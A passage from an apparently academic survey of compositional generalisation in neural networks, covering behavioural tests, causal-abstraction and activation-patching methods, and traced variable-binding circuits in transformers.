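The obvious defence against the charge about behaviour is that people make mistakes too. Lake and Baroni's participants got about one answer in five wrong, even after five people were excluded for failing attention checks. If people still count as systematic, a network that makes mistakes might too. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone with a systematic ability can make mistakes in using it. But they point out that the network that failed was the version trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni seem to treat as a model of the ability itself.

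Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better than the network on the new strings, but they did not test anyone. People could well get a string wrong if it combines "surround", "after" and "thrice". They seem less likely to make mistakes mostly when the new colour is yellow, or to learn to repeat a disc three or five times but not four. A cheap experiment could settle this, and Goodale and Mascarenhas think it is up to the method's supporters to run it.

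Neither Lake nor Baroni appears to have published a direct reply. The nearest is a general defence of the method in Irie and Lake's *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (2024). They argue that ordinary training gives a network no incentive to handle new combinations, because the score it improves doesn't include performance on them, and that practice problems add this incentive. They suggest that ordinary text gives language models similar practice whenever it introduces a new term and then reuses it in a different phrase. They also concede that a network trained on practice problems will probably not generalise to very different problems.

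This is a functional account, since it explains a network's behaviour by what training rewarded. It explains the jump from 0% to an average of 92.9% and the failures outside the practised range. It doesn't explain the network's difficulty with yellow, because training rewarded correct answers equally for every colour. Explaining that difficulty would require examining this particular network's weights.

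Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni never say how their training guarantees systematic behaviour, or what explains it when it appears. This objection would stand even if the network had made no errors. Whether it is fair depends on what Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) divides the challenge into two parts. The first predicts that networks will fail to match people on tasks that demand compositional generalisation, and the second concerns networks that implement a symbol system. Lake and Baroni's experiment bears directly on the prediction, and a network that passed every such test would refute it. But Goodale and Mascarenhas deny that Fodor and Pylyshyn ever made this prediction.

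Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a symbol system, so even a perfect score would count against them only if the network had no constituents. Lake and Baroni did not look inside their networks, although other researchers have since traced a circuit in a transformer trained on a similar task. Behavioural tests could still show that a training method reliably produces systematic networks, which Woydt and colleagues think would seriously weaken the classical argument. Lake and Baroni's results do not show this. They report that not every run trained successfully, and the best of their networks trained only on correct answers failed on half of Goodale and Mascarenhas's strings at least some of the time.

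### Compositional tests in 2026

Lake and Baroni also gave their task to GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to them. It scored 58% at best, and 14% when they put the examples in random order. These figures are now out of date, but nobody seems to have published a score on this task for a leading 2026 model.

Such a score would be hard to interpret because the 14 examples and ten test strings have been public since 2023, and a newer model may have trained on them. Xu and colleagues make the general point that nobody can be sure a combination is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet.

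Their solution is to show a model all 16 cases of a small task and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input has four letters, each letter has two possible values, and each letter controls four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. A program that treats the letters separately needs a table with 40 entries, while one that lists every case needs 320. When each letter controlled a row, the programs written by OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025, used about 47 entries on average. When each letter controlled four random cells, they used about 318. The programs for the random cells were still almost always right, with an average of 0.07 errors in 16 cases. For these cells, the model had in effect written the kind of lookup table that Block imagined, and it would have scored nearly full marks on a test of its outputs alone. Newer models may well do better.

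Another difficulty is that, even when researchers control all the training data, a seemingly new test task may require only a function the network has already learned. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most common letter. Two different sequences often give the same result. For example, if the most common letter is a vowel, finding it and then keeping only the vowels gives the same result as just finding it.

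When Pruthi and colleagues removed all such overlap, the accuracy of networks trained only on final answers fell to nearly zero. They used a strict criterion, treating two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on as few as 1% of inputs. Networks trained to write out the intermediate results also did worse when operations appeared in different positions from those in training. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that a test combination should count as new only if it computes something new. Many reported successes on compositional tests may not meet this condition.

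Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that the usual tests are too easy in another way. In SCAN and Kim and Linzen's test, the input already contains the parts and their order, so the network only has to interpret them. Qi and colleagues instead gave transformers two 6 × 6 boards of digits and asked for a series of moves that turns one into the other. Each move shifts or swaps rows or columns, or rotates a small block, and a later move can partly undo an earlier one.

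After training on 30 million examples, Qi and colleagues' largest network solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out boards. It solved 55.3% of a set designed to include moves that interact, and 15.8% of the hardest third. Some of the hardest boards needed more moves than any in training, but the network also did worse on the interacting set at solution lengths that appeared in training. Its score recovered to about the ordinary level when Qi and colleagues either reduced the interactions or supplied all the moves except the last. They conclude that existing tests leave out essential parts of systematic generalisation. Another possible reading is that finding the moves is a search problem, which a network might fail at even if it had learned how moves combine. The recovery when they supplied most of the moves fits that reading.

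These networks are tiny by current standards. The largest in Qi and colleagues' study has 88 million parameters (adjustable weights). Size helped a great deal, as the smallest network, with about one million parameters, solved only 16.1% of the interacting set. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) cites evidence that larger networks and more data can produce generalisation to unseen combinations if the training examples cover enough of the possibilities. It adds that most of this evidence comes from supervised or tightly controlled experiments, which do not directly show how the later stages of training change a modern language model's ability to combine what it knows.

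## Testing causal structure by intervening on a network

Networks can give identical answers on every test and still reach them by different steps. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that outputs the sum of three numbers, a, b and c. The network might add a and b first, then c, or it might add b and c first, then a. Because (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), testing the outputs can't show which order the network uses, so a researcher has to examine its internal activations.

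### Why a probe is not enough

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict some variable, such as a + b, from a network's activations. If it succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about that variable but, as in the tensor product example, the network may not use it. Suppose the network has three hidden units:

h₁ = a + b, h₂ = c, h₃ = b + c

The network's output is h₁ + h₂ + 0 × h₃. A probe can read b + c from h₃ without error, yet replacing h₃ with random numbers would never change the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues make the same argument with a small network of their own. The zero weight on h₃ shows that the output doesn't depend on it. In a trained network hardly any weight is exactly zero, so a researcher can't tell from the weights which information affects the output.

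Probes can also do some of the computation themselves. If a layer holds a and b separately, a probe that can add will output a + b even though the network never adds them. Researchers tried to prevent this by keeping probes simple or by checking how much a probe could memorise, but they never settled how powerful a probe should be, according to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

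### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over many inputs. Ablating h₃ changes nothing. Ablating h₁ lowers the output for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 3, so h₁ matters. But ablation doesn't show what a component represents, and it can mislead. If two components do the same job, ablating one may have no effect even though the network was using it. Zero may also be a value the component never takes, so later layers may fail only because their input is unlike anything they received in training. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions with values that arise in the model.

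Activation patching follows that advice by taking the replacement from another run. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces the activations at one location with the saved ones, and lets the later layers continue. If the output moves towards the answer for the source, that location carries information about how the two inputs differ. For example, "A cat rolled Lina" and "A cat rolled Emma" differ only in the name. Meng and colleagues used a form of patching to find where GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower.

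Path patching tests one route through the network. Patching an attention head may affect dozens of components, because all later layers read from the residual stream. Suppose we suspect that head A influences the output by changing where head B attends. We run the base input with A's output taken from the source, hold everything else between A and B at its base value, and record what B now computes. Then we run the base input again and overwrite only B's output with the recorded value. Any change in the answer must come from A's effect on B. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat this as a recursive intervention, because the replacement value comes from a run we had already altered. Researchers can test many such routes to identify a circuit, the subset of components and connections that produces a given behaviour.

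### Two ways to add three numbers

An interchange intervention is the same operation as activation patching, but the researcher starts with an algorithm and works out in advance what each swap should do. For the addition network, the two algorithms imply different results. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 7).

| Algorithm | Output for the base | Intermediate value from the source | Output after the swap |
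|---|---|---|---|
| Add a + b, then c | 6 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Add b + c, then a | 6 | 5 + 7 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |

The researcher now makes the swap at some location in the network. An output of 12 is evidence that the location holds a + b and that later layers use it, while 13 is evidence for b + c. If the output stays at 6, the location made no difference to this answer. If it becomes 16, which is the source's sum, the location carries everything that determines the answer. Other results are possible. For example, a network that computes the sum both ways and averages the results would output 9 after a swap of a + b alone, which neither algorithm predicts.

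One swap is not enough. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), as in Geiger, Lu and colleagues' illustration, both algorithms would have predicted 12. The predictions coincide whenever a and c change by the same amount from base to source. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, and the network matches the algorithm exactly only if it does so on every pair.

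A match also shows what a location does not contribute. In a fully connected network, the units that hold a + b also receive c, and their activations may correlate with it. But if swapping those activations never changes the contribution of c, later layers are not getting c from those units.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues also applied the method to language. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, using sentences such as "every baker eats no bread". The training set contained just enough examples for a simple symbolic model to get the whole test right, so a good score required systematic generalisation. BERT, a transformer, scored 88.5%, and an LSTM scored 46.3%. One hypothesis was that a successful network first works out how the two sentences' objects are related, then uses that relation to judge the full sentences. Interchange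 interventions showed that BERT partly had this kind of structure and that the LSTM did not. This fits the idea that the structure explains BERT's success but doesn't establish it, because BERT had already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, while the LSTM started from random weights.

### Causal abstraction

The theory behind these experiments treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the others. In a network, the variables are activations and the rules come from the weights. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables with fixed values.

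Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. An alignment links them in two ways. It assigns each variable X in the algorithm a set of units in the network, Π_X, such that no unit belongs to two variables, though some may belong to none. It also supplies a function π_X that says which value of X each pattern of activity in those units stands for. Taken together, these functions give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on one to interventions on the other. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network, the basic form of causal abstraction, if for every intervention i that ω can translate:

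τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L_i is the network under the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, while on the right, we translate the intervention and then run the algorithm. For example, suppose i sets the inputs to (1, 2, 3) and the units for a + b to their activations on (4, 5, 7). Then ω(i) sets the algorithm's inputs to (1, 2, 3) and its intermediate sum to 9, and both sides should give 12.

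In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), having a particular causal structure means satisfying a set of counterfactuals, statements about what would happen under interventions. On this view, once every swap produces the predicted output, there is no further fact about whether the network "really" computes a + b.

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and source were always the same input, this would be ordinary task accuracy.

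### Distributed alignment search

The definition so far requires each variable to have its own units, and trained networks seldom work that way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a small example in which two units store two binary values, x₁ and x₂, on axes tilted by 20 degrees. The activations are roughly:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Overwriting either unit changes both values. If we rotate the axes back by 20 degrees, each value has its own coordinate, and we can change one without the other.

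Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose a layer and the number of coordinates, k, to give the variable. Start with an arbitrary rotation R.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and apply R to the layer's activations from each run.
3. Copy the k coordinates from the source into the base, undo the rotation, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjust R to reduce the mismatch. The network's weights stay as they are.

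After many rounds, the researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in finding R.

Atticus Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard discuss a success of this method in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, is to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the same relation holds in both. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. In a network that had learned the task, researchers found no sets of units that corresponded to this algorithm, but they did find a correspondence after rotating the network's activations.

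### Can every network run every algorithm?

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, the function that says which activations stand for which variable. The theory allows any reversible function to play this part, however complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without further restrictions, this makes causal abstraction trivial. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

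- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each variable in the algorithm a unit in a suitable order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

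These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the condition about different activations, if we ignore rounding. The condition about outputs can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models in practice.

The proof relies twice on our freedom to choose the map. Each input produces distinct activations, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, so we can choose a map that recodes the activations so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. We can then work out anything the algorithm computes from that input using any one coordinate. This first use of the map only relabels states that the network already reaches.

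A swap combines coordinates from different runs into codes that no ordinary input produces. The map must turn each new code back into activations, but nothing so far determines which ones, so we can choose activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. There are always enough such activations for each code to have its own, so the map stays reversible.

For the addition network, one map could send the relevant code to activations that produce 12. Another map, for the algorithm that adds b and c first, could send its code to activations that produce 13. Both claims would then be true of the same network. Each map in effect contains a table of the right answers, much like Block's conversation machine, and the network only has to output them.

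The proof shows that such maps exist, but it doesn't show that they can be found in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn them for language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, in this case Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it uses that order to pick the name. Sutter and colleagues trained a reversible neural network on a million interventions to serve as the alignment map.

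With these maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, where choosing at random between the two names would give about 50%. The largest model began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect interchange-intervention accuracy before, during and after that point. The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because it assumes that the network already performs the task. The experiment therefore weakens the case for the method more than the theorem alone does, since it suggests that the map itself can learn much of the task.

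Rotations, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify allowing only rotations or other linear maps, though these results make the restriction intuitively appealing.

### Restricting the map to linear functions

There is a reasonable case for linear maps. An attention head starts by multiplying the vector at each position by a matrix, so it can easily use a variable that lies along fixed directions. A map that can only rotate is also much less able to compute the algorithm itself than a more flexible one.

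However, a network need not store its variables linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would miss this structure. As of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, but they note that much of the research on these models assumes linearity. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues would rather treat linearity as a hypothesis to test than build it into the theory.

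Linear maps can also make a false account look right. Consider another network for adding three numbers, with these hidden units:

u = a + b + c, v = a + b − c, w = b + c − a

The network outputs u and ignores v and w, so it adds all three numbers in a single step. But u + v = 2(a + b) and u − v = 2c, so rotating the u and v axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to a + b and another proportional to c. Swapping in a + b = 9 from the source while keeping c = 3 from the base sets u to 12, so the network outputs 12. Similarly, u + w = 2(b + c) and u − w = 2a, and swapping in b + c = 12 while keeping a = 1 gives 13. Each algorithm has a rotation that yields perfect accuracy on every possible pair of base and source inputs, although the network follows neither algorithm.

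Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an equivalent circuit for the task with two pairs of objects that computes the final answer in one step and also records whether the first pair matches, in a variable it never uses. Makelov and colleagues gave a related warning in 2024, cited by Sutter and colleagues, that changing a set of directions can alter behaviour by activating a parallel pathway. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that such cases may result from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that they depend on what one means by a cause.

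Ablation would expose the problem in the addition network. Deleting v and w leaves every ordinary output unchanged, but the swaps stop working because they relied on those units to separate a + b from c. It therefore seems sensible to require that an alignment use only directions that later layers use, since a part that the network doesn't use cannot help to explain what the network does. This reason does not depend on a preference for simple maps.

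### Requiring the map to generalise

Another response is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to find it. In their main experiment, Sutter and colleagues tested on new sentences that could reuse names from training. When the test used entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the fully trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and rotations did reasonably well. So non-linear maps can reveal a difference between the trained and untrained models if the test is strict enough.

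The reason for this demand is that a researcher who knows how a network works should be able to predict what it will do with a new input, which a table of answers can't provide. The theorem doesn't undermine the demand, because it doesn't cover whether anyone can learn a map from limited data that also works beyond that data.

It is less clear which inputs count as new. The untrained model passed on new sentences and failed on new names, and the theory of causal abstraction does not determine which test is the right one. Behavioural tests of systematic generalisation face the same difficulty. A failure can also be the researcher's fault. Sutter and colleagues found no good alignment in one of five trained copies of the largest Pythia model, even with the original names, and they suspect they had not trained the map well enough. Generalisation alone would also not rule out the rotations in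 the network that ignores v and w, because those rotations work for all numbers.

### Implementation and representation

Geiger, Harding and Icard approach the problem through the older philosophical question of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. In the 1980s and 1990s, Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that a naive answer implies that almost anything implements almost any computation. Many philosophers hoped that adding causal and counterfactual conditions would prevent this. Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of the old argument because it holds even with those conditions.

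Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of it, perhaps after a reversible change of variables. They connect this to representation and, like Millière and Buckner, require that a representation carry information, be used by the system and be capable of error. In the algorithm for pairs of objects, one variable represents whether the second pair matches. If we set it to "different" when the objects are the same, it misrepresents them, and the final answer is wrong. A network that implements the algorithm has a state with the same causal role and therefore, on this view, the same content.

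Tying representation to implementation doesn't rule out the trivial cases. If every network implements every algorithm for its task, it also represents whatever those algorithms' variables represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that even their circuit with the unused variable satisfies all three conditions.

They answer that the right restriction depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants only to control one precisely defined behaviour may have no reason to reject a strange map, since it identifies the changes that would produce each result. They even suggest reading the theorem as good news, because it guarantees that such controls exist, though finding them may be impractical. But researchers usually want to know what a system will do in situations they haven't tested. A child who compares shapes and faces by the obvious algorithm should also succeed with shapes and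 arrows, if the child can tell whether two arrows match. They argue that for predictions like this, the states in the explanation must be "native to how the system works".

There is some evidence that well-chosen maps help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models. Locating these variables helped predict whether a model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as a question about prices with the currency changed.

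The proposal's weak point is that Geiger, Harding and Icard don't define "native". If the purpose of a map is to find the native states, we can't use those states to choose the map. Successful prediction gives an independent check, so their proposal works best as a reason to require that maps generalise. Linearity is then a useful guess about which maps will generalise, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect that the right guess may differ between brains and artificial networks.

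### What this means for the classical demand

The classical account requires constituents to have causal effects, so that changing one changes the output as its content predicts. Interchange interventions test this directly, and an alignment map makes the test possible even when the constituent has no units of its own. This answers much of Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that a constituent must be present as a separate piece before it can cause anything.

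But the theorem shows that efficacy alone is too easy to satisfy. If we allow any reversible map, a large enough network that had only memorised all the answers would also have efficacious constituents, so having them cannot explain why another network generalises.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's own restriction was that constituents must be physical parts of the whole. The nearest equivalent in a network is to require each variable to have its own units and allow no change of axes. This would exclude the maps in the proof, but also the network that compares pairs of objects, whose variables appear only after a rotation. A classicist who wants to explain trained networks needs a condition between these extremes, and a reason for it other than that it makes constituents appear.

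Once researchers fix the class of maps and the test inputs, interventions can distinguish between networks, as they did between the trained and untrained Pythia models. A defender of functional accounts would therefore go too far in concluding that there is no fact about which algorithm a network runs and that we should specify only its function. But a claim about a network's algorithm is incomplete unless it specifies which maps and inputs it covers.

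Systematic generalisation requires a shared constituent to play the same role wherever it occurs, so one map must work for all the fillers, including some that the researcher did not use to find it. This is close to Davies's requirement of a common causal factor. In the networks that learned about Lina, a researcher could find a map using only swaps among other names, then use the same map to replace Lina with Emma inside the network. If this works only after the researcher has adjusted the map on sentences about Lina, the connection between Lina and the other names may come from the map rather than the network.

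## Two transformers whose binding mechanisms have been traced

A network could treat all fillers alike by tracking each item's position and looking up the item itself only at the end. Researchers have found mechanisms of roughly this kind in two small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks. Both tasks require the network to bind values (colours or digits) to the letters that stand for them.

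### Matching positions to choose a colour

*An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) describes the smaller network, whose task resembles Lake and Baroni's invented language. The network has two layers that process the input and two that produce the answer, with eight attention heads in each layer. Every training episode defines its own small language, in which letters stand either for colours or for functions that arrange colours. After training on 10,000 episodes, the network answered 98% of 2,000 new ones correctly. A new episode could reuse some definitions from training, but never the whole combination of definitions from a training episode.

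Suppose an episode contains the definitions A = red, B = blue, D = pink and A S D = pink red. The function S evidently swaps its two arguments. The question is B S A, so the correct answer is red, blue. The network finds it in five steps:

1. Each letter in the colour definitions attends to the same letter in the question and picks up its position there. The A in "A = red" now carries "third", and the B in "B = blue" carries "first".
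2. Each colour attends to the letter that stands for it and picks up the letter's position. Red now carries "third" and blue carries "first".
3. Each colour on the right of the function's definition attends to the matching letter on the left. Pink matches D, which is third in "A S D", so this pink carries "third". The red beside it matches A and carries "first".
4. Before writing the first colour, the network attends to the first colour on the right of the function's definition. This is pink, from which it picks up "third".
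5. A head in the last layer uses "third" as its query. The query matches the key of the colour that stands third in the question, which is red, and the head copies red to the output.

For the second colour, the network repeats the last two steps. It picks up "first" from the second colour in the function's definition and writes blue. The network turns the definition of S into a list of positions, "third, first", and fills the list with colours from the question, without any of these heads representing swapping as such.

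The third step uses two heads. One fetches the position of D in the whole input, and the other fetches the position of S. Tang and colleagues suppose that the network compares the two positions to work out where D stands in the definition, but they did not trace the comparison.

### Removing heads and swapping positions

Tang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. The head in the fifth step contributed most to the correct answers. In over 90% of cases, it attended most strongly to the colour the network wrote next for the first three colours of an answer, and two similar heads partly took over for later colours. They then looked for the earlier heads that supplied the fifth-step head's keys and queries. Activations along both the key and query routes clustered by position.

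Tang and colleagues destroyed these clusters by removing the head that carries out the first step, together with a similar one. The colours then no longer carried positions after the second step. On the query side, the two heads in the third step still supplied the positions after they removed all the other reading heads, and removing either of the two disrupted the positions. These results establish where the position information comes from. They are less direct evidence about behaviour, because the researchers measured the effect on the clusters and on the last head's attention, and did not report how many answers became wrong.

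Normally A passes on "third" and B passes on "first". For a sharper test, the researchers swapped the two, so that red would carry "first" and blue "third", and held the last head's queries fixed. If this head works by matching positions, its query for "third" should now lead to blue. Its attention did move from red to blue, but the researchers could not fully control which colours the network wrote. They explain that several heads do similar work, so they would have had to change all of them together.

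### Following a chain of assignments

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied a larger network, with 37.8 million parameters and 12 layers. (This is Yiwei Wu, not the Wu who tested the Lina networks.) Each input is a program of 17 lines. Sixteen lines set a variable equal to a digit or to an earlier variable, and the last line asks for the value of one variable. For example, a program might contain b = 8, q = b and z = q, and end by asking for z. The answer, 8, is found by following a chain of three assignments, and other lines lead to wrong digits. Chains in the training programs had one to four assignments.

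Training went through three phases. In the first 800 steps, the network learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the network began using shortcuts, giving the digit on the first line or sometimes the second. These worked so often because the program generator favoured long chains, which tend to start early. In the third phase, accuracy rose above 99.9%. Five more runs from different random starts went through the same phases. Another network, trained without 10% of the possible pairings of variables and numbers, did about as well on a test that included those pairings.

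In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) suggest why transformers learn superficial patterns first. The training signal that reaches an attention score is proportional to the attention the position already receives. If a head's score for an equals sign is 5 higher than its score for the relevant variable, the variable gets at most about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, of the attention, so training barely changes its score. In a small transformer that learned assignments and then sums, attention went first to symbols such as "=" and moved to the variables as accuracy rose. Wu's shortcuts involve digits on early lines rather than punctuation, so the argument applies to them only by analogy.

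To trace the mechanism behind the third phase, Wu and colleagues patched in activations from programs that differed only in the digit at the start of the chain, say 3 instead of 8. In higher layers, the position where patching made the network answer 3 was further along the chain, moving from the 8 to the b in "q = b", then to the q in "z = q", and finally to the question. So the value moves down the chain by roughly one link per layer, and the residual stream at each position serves as a memory cell.

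The researchers also found separate sets of directions for values and for variable names. Swapping only the value directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87% of the time. They found no complete table of variables and values at any single position, since the best linear probe recovered only 31% of the assigned values. But if each line's position holds that line's variable and value, the network has such a table spread across the program.

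The account is weakest for long chains. With four assignments, the signal disappeared after the second. Yet Wu and colleagues report high accuracy on chains of up to 13 assignments, provided the answer is not on the first two lines. A mechanism that needs about one layer per link could not follow the longest of these chains in a 12-layer network. Either the network has some other way to follow long chains, or the test is easier than it appears. If these programs still had 16 assignments, a chain of 13 would leave only three other lines, so the network would have few wrong digits to choose from.

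### A surviving shortcut

The network kept its first-line shortcut after learning the general mechanism. When the answer is on the first line, the digit usually goes straight to the final position in an early layer instead of down the chain. Patching the digit there changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. When the answer is elsewhere, the general mechanism overrides the shortcut. The second-line shortcut was active only in the early phase.

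The shortcut can't be detected from a score of 99.9% on ordinary programs, but it showed up in behaviour when Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy remained high if the answer was on the second line or later. If it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 lines or more than 17.

### Indices in large language models

Each of these networks learned a single artificial task, but researchers have found related mechanisms in large language models. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama and Qwen models with up to 405 billion parameters. The models read short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The models mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. To answer a question, a model first determines whether the answer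 is the first or second drink, then uses that number to retrieve the drink's name.

The evidence comes from copying activations between stories in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose the answer to one story is coffee, its second drink, and the answer to another is tea, its first drink. When the researchers copied the middle-layer activations at the final position from the tea story into the coffee story, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story. When they copied activations from later layers, it answered "tea". The middle layers therefore carried only the drink's place in the order, and here the copying changed the model's answer as well as its attention.

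*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes a closer parallel to Tang's circuit. Oh and Demberg told models which box contained which object, exchanged the contents of two boxes, and asked what was in one of them. In a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model. In one group of these heads, changing either the index in the query or the indices in the keys redirected attention to the other box's tokens. Changing both largely cancelled the effect, as expected if the heads match the query's index to those in the keys.

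But the match was imperfect, since changing the query altered which box received the most attention in only 47% of cases. The same pattern was much weaker in a larger Gemma model, and in two Llama models the information was mainly in the keys. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models may share a strategy but carry it out differently.

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) transferred an index between texts. After lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", Zhou measured how a model's activations changed when the question was about Bob instead of Alice. Zhou averaged this change over many lists to get a vector for moving from the first fact to the second, then added vectors of this kind to the activations for new lists of four facts, with different names and foods. Qwen gave the food from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma in 54% and Llama in 36%. With random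 vectors of the same length, the models almost never gave that food.

These indices give the position of a fact, not of a name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact, and a question about her puts the model in the state for "second". The general strategy of the small networks therefore carries over to large models, at least for short and mostly artificial texts, but the exact circuits do not, since they differ even between models of similar size.

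### Is a position index a constituent?

In Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, constituents such as "John" and "loves" contribute to what a thought is about. A position index does not, because "third" refers to a place in the text and is the same whether the third item is red or blue. It is more like the letter P in their rule for inferring P from P&Q, or an address in a computer's memory. Classical systems also use such devices to access constituents.

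The better candidate for a structured representation is the state at a colour's position, which combines "red" with "third". The index is the role and the colour is the filler, and each contributes the same thing in other combinations. Tang and colleagues changed the index without changing the colour, but they showed only that attention followed the index, so their evidence that it controls the network's behaviour is incomplete. Wu and colleagues have stronger evidence, because swapping only a variable's name or only its value usually had the predicted effect on the answer.

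Neither result depends on a very flexible alignment map. Tang and colleagues swapped the network's own position vectors. Wu and colleagues selected directions by how well they predicted names and digits, and only then tested the effect of swapping them.

In large models, an index can also reflect meaning. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a grid in the activations of Llama and Qwen models with about 8 billion parameters. One axis gives the order of the people or things in a text, and the other gives the order of the relations, such as where someone was born and where they live now. Moving activations from one cell towards another changed the answers to match. But relations with similar meanings also had similar places in the grid. Such an index carries information about the relation's meaning as well as its position,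 which makes it more like an ordinary constituent.

A classicist could say that all these networks merely implement symbol systems. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how a transformer could process symbols, and argues that finding such mechanisms in trained language models would vindicate symbolic theory. The classicist's description is reasonable for the general mechanism in Wu's network, but it doesn't cover the whole network, because a program that followed assignments would not fail on first-line answers when the number of lines changed.

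### Is a shared attention head a common cause?

Davies required that a single mechanism operate in all the related cases. Tang's last head nearly meets this requirement. It selects colours whatever the letters and functions mean in a given episode, although similar heads provide some help. In Wu's network, one head helps carry values across both the second and third links of a chain, while other heads handle the first. The evidence for a common cause is therefore stronger for the later links than for chains as a whole.

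A single head can perform more than one task, so finding the same head involved in two cases is not enough to show that they have a common cause. For example, one of Tang's heads for finding positions in a function's definition also helps pair colours with letters. To count as a common cause, the shared component should also receive the relevant information in the same form in both cases.

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied a two-layer transformer that adds two numbers, wrapping around to zero at 59. Each number can appear directly or as a variable with an assigned value. Just before the last feed-forward block, the activations were nearly identical for "3 + 4" and for the same sum with variables in place of the numbers. Given only the two numbers' vectors, that block and the output layer added 99.94% of all pairs correctly. The full network was also over 99% accurate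 on pairs that never appeared in training, either directly or through variables.

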